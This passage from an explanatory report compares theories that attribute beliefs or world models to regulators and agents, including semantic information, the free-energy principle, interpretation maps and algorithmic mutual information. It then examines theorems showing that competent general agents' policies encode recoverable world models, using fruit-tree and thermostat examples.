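Three theories in this report assign something like a belief to a system's internal state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use semantic content, the free-energy principle uses a synchronisation map, and Virgo and colleagues use an interpretation map. These can give the same state different meanings.

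Suppose the food in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's row of five locations never runs out. The agent walks to its target and stays there, and it survives indefinitely if the food is at the target or right next to it. As before, its target is always correct at the start.

| Agent's target | Semantic content | Synchronisation map | Interpretation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food at 1 or 2 | Food at 1 | Food at 1 or 2 |
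| 2 | Food at 1 or 2 | Food at 2 | Food at 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Food at 3 | Food at 3 | Food at 2, 3 or 4 |
| 4 | Food at 4 or 5 | Food at 4 | Food at 3, 4 or 5 |
| 5 | Food at 4 or 5 | Food at 5 | Food at 4 or 5 |

As before, the synchronisation map keeps every distinction that the agent's target makes, if the map's conditions hold, while semantic content drops the useless ones. The intervention used to find the semantic content has to sort the locations into groups that don't overlap, and an agent must survive with any target from the same group as the food. Locations 2, 3 and 4 can't form one group here, because an agent that settled at 2 would starve if the food were at 4. The three best groupings each have two pairs and a single location, which leaves 1.52 of the original 2.32 bits. The table shows the symmetrical one.

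The interpretation map in the table comes from the largest regulating set, which contains every combination that lets the agent survive. Each belief is a list of the places where the food could be without the agent starving. These lists can overlap, and they depend on what would let the agent survive rather than on what it has evidence for. An observer could instead choose a smaller regulating set in which the target always matches the food exactly. That set is also forward-closed, and its beliefs are the same as in the synchronisation column.

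Also, only the interpretation map has to assign beliefs that follow from one another as the system changes, although the path-based version of the free-energy principle comes closer to meeting this requirement than the steady-state version.

Virgo and colleagues cite Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of semantic information as an example of Conant and Ashby's continuing influence. The example is odd because Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid the question of internal models and never argue that a system must model its environment to survive. A rock has a model under Virgo and colleagues' theorem but almost no semantic information, so the two theories measure different things, but both assign content to a state based on what helps the system succeed.

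The connection to the free-energy principle is closer but still vague. Virgo and colleagues began their work partly to understand Friston's 2019 monograph without some of its approximations and technical assumptions. They see a resemblance between deriving beliefs from a steady state and deriving them from a regulating set, but don't know whether their result relates to the principle in any precise way.

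### What an attributed model explains

If an observer can always attribute a model to a good regulator, the attribution can't explain why the regulator succeeds. The theorem is an equivalence, so saying that the thermostat has suitable beliefs about the room is another way of saying that it keeps the room's temperature within limits. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their belief and goal maps as the regulating set and the good set "in disguise".

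Their view that real patterns in the system lie behind any interpretation is still reasonable, because not every assignment of beliefs is consistent. For instance, an observer who read the thermostat's "off" as the belief that the room is cool would also have to conclude that it expects the room to freeze. But we may be able to describe a real pattern just as well without mentioning beliefs. If someone points a hairdryer at the thermostat's sensor, we can predict that the thermostat will stay off, either because it "believes" that the room is warm or because it switches off when its sensor is warm. Attributing a model to the thermostat gives us no new predictions, so by that standard it isn't worth doing. It is worth attributing one to the detective, because nobody could list in advance how she would respond to every combination of clues, but we can often predict her next move from what she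 has learned and whom she suspects.

A measure of non-triviality could turn this contrast into a matter of degree. Virgo and colleagues say there is much more to work out here, but they don't propose a measure. The amount of detail in a device's beliefs is unsuitable, because the clock has more detailed beliefs than the thermostat. Transfer entropy from the environment to the device is better. If the sun shines on half of the steps when the thermostat is off, the thermostat is off two-thirds of the time, and on each of those steps the environment determines which of two equally likely states comes next. The transfer entropy is therefore 0.67 bits per step on average, compared with zero for the clock and the doorstop. But in a room with no sunshine, the same thermostat also scores zero, because its next state can be predicted from its present one. So the measure applies to a device in a particular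 environment, not to the device alone.

Transfer entropy also doesn't show whether a device combines new evidence with old. The thermostat's next state depends only on its latest reading. The agent in the first section that counted readings of "A" and "B" can go from 0 to 1 or from 3 to 4 on the same reading, so its state retains what it has already learned. One could measure this by how much the present state improves the prediction of the next one when the latest reading is already known. The thermostat and the doorstop would score zero, but the clock would score well merely because it keeps time. Both measures would be needed to separate the counting agent from all three.

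*The Algorithmic Regulator* offers a different graded measure, based on the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. If W is the world, R the regulator and K the length of the shortest program, their mutual algorithmic information is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

This is the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. The paper counts any positive value as an internal model, so even the on/off thermostat has a highly compressed one. Unlike transfer entropy, the measure includes information that a designer built in. A clock whose long, irregular schedule happened to match one room's needs would share many bits with that room, even though it sensed nothing.

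The paper goes on to argue that successful regulation is evidence of such shared information. It scores a regulator by Δ, the number of bits by which it shortens the description of the world's output compared with leaving the world unregulated. It then proves that the probability of any particular world and regulator, given the regulated output, is at most a constant times

2^M × 2^(−Δ)

so that a pair with a large Δ and a small M is very improbable.

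This shows less than it seems to. A radio playing static can be silenced with noise-cancelling headphones or a mute button. The headphones have to produce the exact opposite of the static, so they share a great deal of information with it, whereas the mute button achieves the same Δ but shares almost none. The theorem gives the mute button a low probability only because it calculates that probability from the silence alone, and silence rarely comes from a complicated world. Someone who has also heard the static knows that this world is complicated. A mute button is then about as short an explanation of the silence as a device that contains a copy of the static. M can never exceed K(R), so a very simple regulator can't have much of a model however well it works. The paper describes its result as a statement about how one can represent a regulator, not about its mechanism. The shortest program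 is also impossible to compute in general, so researchers would have to estimate these quantities with ordinary compression software.

All three measures could help rank the doorstop, the thermostat and the detective, and they would make it possible to study empirically how much of a model a regulator has. They wouldn't show that the regulator uses its model to plan. On a single task, a good enough reflex can always do as well as a planner, so a better test of planning would give the same agent many different goals.

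## When flexible behaviour implies a model of the world

An agent whose goals keep changing can't rely on a fixed reflex. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this intuition. If an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment responds to its actions. The paper is about artificial agents, but the proof applies to anything that meets its conditions.

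The theorem bears on an old dispute in robotics. In 1991 Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit internal representations. Engineers have since trained many "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without being designed to predict the effects of their actions. Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently general agent trained this way still learns a model of the world.

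### What counts as competence

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state and follows a policy, a rule that picks one action given the goal and everything that has happened so far.

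The simplest goals specify something to achieve now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals string these together in a fixed order, or offer several sequences as alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would reach some goal 40% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 has to reach it at least 30% of the time. The definition doesn't mention beliefs, planning or rationality.

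From the policy of such an agent, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When the true probability is 0.5, the estimate from a perfect agent with goals of depth 201 is within 0.05 of it. Halving the error takes goals about four times as deep. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would need goals about ten times as deep as the perfect agent's for the same accuracy. So even an agent that performs far worse than the best possible one must have an accurate model in its policy if it maintains that performance on very deep goals.

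### Ten shakes of a fruit tree

Suppose fruit falls from a tree with probability 0.3 each time an animal shakes it. A researcher who doesn't know this probability can find it by offering the animal a series of choices. If the animal first turns left, its goal is for at most k of its ten shakes to bring down fruit. If it first turns right, its goal is for more than k to do so.

| k | Chance of success after turning left | Chance of success after turning right | Better choice |
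|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 3, so the researcher estimates the probability as 3/10. These goals have a depth of 21 (one step for the turn and two for each shake), and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may turn the wrong way when the chances are close. It can turn left at k = 2, because 38% is more than half of 62%, but not at k = 1, because 15% is less than half of 85%. Its first left turn must come at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate will be between 0.2 and 0.4. The test can miss rare events altogether. If fruit fell only one time in twenty, ten shakes would most likely bring down none, so a perfect agent would turn left every time, just as it would if the tree were bare.

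The researcher repeats this for every combination of state, action and outcome, and needs to observe only the agent's first turn each time, not the shaking. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a certain depth, but the proof uses only a small family of goals for each transition.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that these goals test whether an agent can judge which of two events is more likely, not whether it moves intelligently. Because "eventually" sets no deadline, an animal that wandered at random between shakes would succeed as often as one that took the shortest path back to the tree. The theorem is about flexible behaviour, but its proof relies on something closer to skill at judging probabilities.

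Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below 1/2. The limit makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn, and then does as well as it can, always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing about the tree can be inferred from its choices. Another extension covers agents that see only part of the environment's state, though recovery can fail if all the states look alike to the agent.

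### Recovering a model that was already there

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a long run of one outcome and a shorter run of the other. With the fruit tree, a perfect agent would choose two successes in a row (9%) over ten failures in a row (2.8%), but ten failures over three successes (2.7%). The researcher then finds the success probability at which ten failures would be as likely as two and a half successes, which is about 0.28.

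The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with randomly generated transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned from random trajectories of 500 to 10,000 steps. Richens and colleagues trained ten agents for each length and measured the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Maximum goal depth | Agents trained on 500 steps | Agents trained on 4,000 steps | Agents trained on 10,000 steps |
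|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly improved the models recovered from agents trained on 500 steps. These agents had tried each action in each state only about five times, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. Every agent also failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This is encouraging because real agents also handle some goals much better than others.

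But all the agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from their trajectories. The recovery procedure had no access to this model, so the experiment shows that one can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

### Agents with fewer goals

Richens and colleagues prove that no such recovery is possible for an agent that pursues only immediate goals, even if it pursues them perfectly. Suppose an animal wants fruit at the next step and can shake either of two trees. It only has to know which tree is more likely to drop fruit. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2 as if they were 0.9 and 0.8, and if they were equal, either choice would be optimal. The animal's choices therefore set no limits on any single probability, though they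 may reveal which of the two is larger.

An agent can also look far ahead and still have only one goal. The LessWrong forum post *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* explains a result about agents that maximise one reward over time. If all transition probabilities are equally plausible beforehand, learning the optimal policy provides log₂(number of actions) bits of information for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Specifying the transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits, since each can be any number between 0 and 1. The policy gives the best action in each state but not how much better it is than the others, which only further goals can reveal.

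### Certifying a model piece by piece

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that universal competence is "generically unattainable". If an agent manages some task only 90% as often as the best possible agent, it will manage the task seven times in a row only 48% as often, and with enough repetitions its relative performance falls below any fixed standard. The proof covers imperfect agents that follow a fixed rule without memory, and it allows goals of unlimited depth. It makes uniform competence at very deep goals look unrealistic, but it doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth.

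Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between achieving exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. In ten shakes of the fruit tree, a perfect agent prefers exactly three successes to either two or four, which puts the probability between 0.27 and 0.36. If the true probability is in the range that the agent's choices imply, they certify the transition and take a value near the middle of the range, here 0.32, as the estimate. For n attempts, the error for a certified transition is at most

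1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With 100 shakes and a failure rate of 0.01, this bound is 0.007, compared with 0.046 from the 2025 theorem. However, its second term doesn't shrink as the number of shakes grows, so at a failure rate of 0.1 the 2025 bound becomes tighter after about 300 shakes.

The certificate requires the true probability, or a good independent estimate of it. An auditor with a trusted simulator can use the certificate to find out which parts of a known world an agent understands, but not to learn about an unknown world. The auditor compares the agent's first choices with the probability they already have, and doesn't watch the agent carry out its goals.

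Lu and colleagues tested the method on ten agents in a world with 20 states. With 100 attempts per goal, 7.3% of the transitions they examined passed at a failure rate of 0.01, and 29.2% passed at 0.1. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. These agents also planned with explicit models.

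Some of the other results are puzzling. In an Atari-based environment, the reported average error was 0.053 at 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.01. The formula allows an error of no more than about 0.008 for any certified transition, so if the reported average is for certified transitions, it conflicts with the theorem.

### Can competence replace the assumption of a model?

Active inference assumes that agents have models. Richens and colleagues suggest starting instead with competence, which is measurable, and deriving the model from it. They describe their theorem as a strong theoretical justification for frameworks such as active inference, and as a way to formalise the idea behind Friston's remark that an agent is a model of its world.

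The theorem avoids a weakness of the arguments in earlier sections, which let an observer attribute a model to almost anything. A random or constant response would fail Richens and colleagues' test of competence, and the model they recover must be close to the truth.

This model differs from the generative model that active inference assumes, which contains the agent's own beliefs. Those beliefs can be false, as they were for the simulated arm that produced handwriting. Richens and colleagues can recover an agent's own beliefs only by redefining competence as success by the standards of the agent's own model. The procedure then returns that model, but this version assumes that the agent has one.

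The recovered probabilities also leave out some causal knowledge. If a barometer and the air pressure always change together, an agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which one causes the other to change. If someone broke the barometer, the agent would need that knowledge. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

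A researcher may be able to recover a model from an agent's policy even if the model isn't a separate part of the agent and the agent never consults it. Suppose an engineer works out the best turn for each value of k and gives a robot a list that says to turn right for 0, 1 and 2, and left from 3 to 10. The robot chooses perfectly, and a researcher who offers it the series of choices will recover the probability of 0.3. In a sense the list records this probability, as a tally of three right turns. But the robot has learned nothing, and it can't use the list to decide whether the tree is worth a long walk. If a planner's stored probability changed from 0.3 to 0.6, the planner would turn right instead of left at 3, 4 and 5, and it might also walk further to reach the tree, whereas changing one entry in the robot's list would change only one turn. An experimenter who could alter the inside of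 an agent could use this difference to tell the two apart.

Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. "Contain" is therefore a better word than "need" in the conference version's title, *General agents need world models*, because "need" could suggest that the agent has to use the model. Some researchers define "world model" so broadly that this distinction matters less. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies the term to any learned representation that captures enough about an environment to support understanding, prediction or decisions.

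The number of possible goals is a better reason to expect something more than a list. With 20 states and 5 actions, goals of depth one alone could specify about 10³⁰ different sets of state-action pairs. No physical agent could store a separate answer for each, so an agent that handled them all would have to work out its answers from something more compact. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem. It doesn't show whether the compact thing is a simulator, and it is weaker for the small family of goals that the proof uses, because a list could cover those.

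Competence is also harder to measure than the proposal implies. The definition compares an agent with the best possible one, and calculating how well the best possible agent would do generally requires the transition probabilities. A researcher can calculate this in a simulated world, but would first need a good model of the forest to calculate it for an animal living there.

The theorem is least informative about the systems that Kolchinsky and Wolpert and the free-energy theorists set out to explain. A system whose only goal is to persist doesn't have the range of goals that the proof needs. Staying alive for the next hundred steps can be written as a goal of depth 100, but it is a single goal, and a bacterium can't be given a different one, such as collecting exactly three sugar molecules. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, and a dead organism can't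 return to a living state. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have needed models because they had to succeed at varied tasks on the first attempt, when failure could kill them. That may be true, but a world in which failure is fatal doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's food-seeking agent depends on information about where its food is, but it uses that information for only one purpose, so its success gives no reason to expect a model of anything else.
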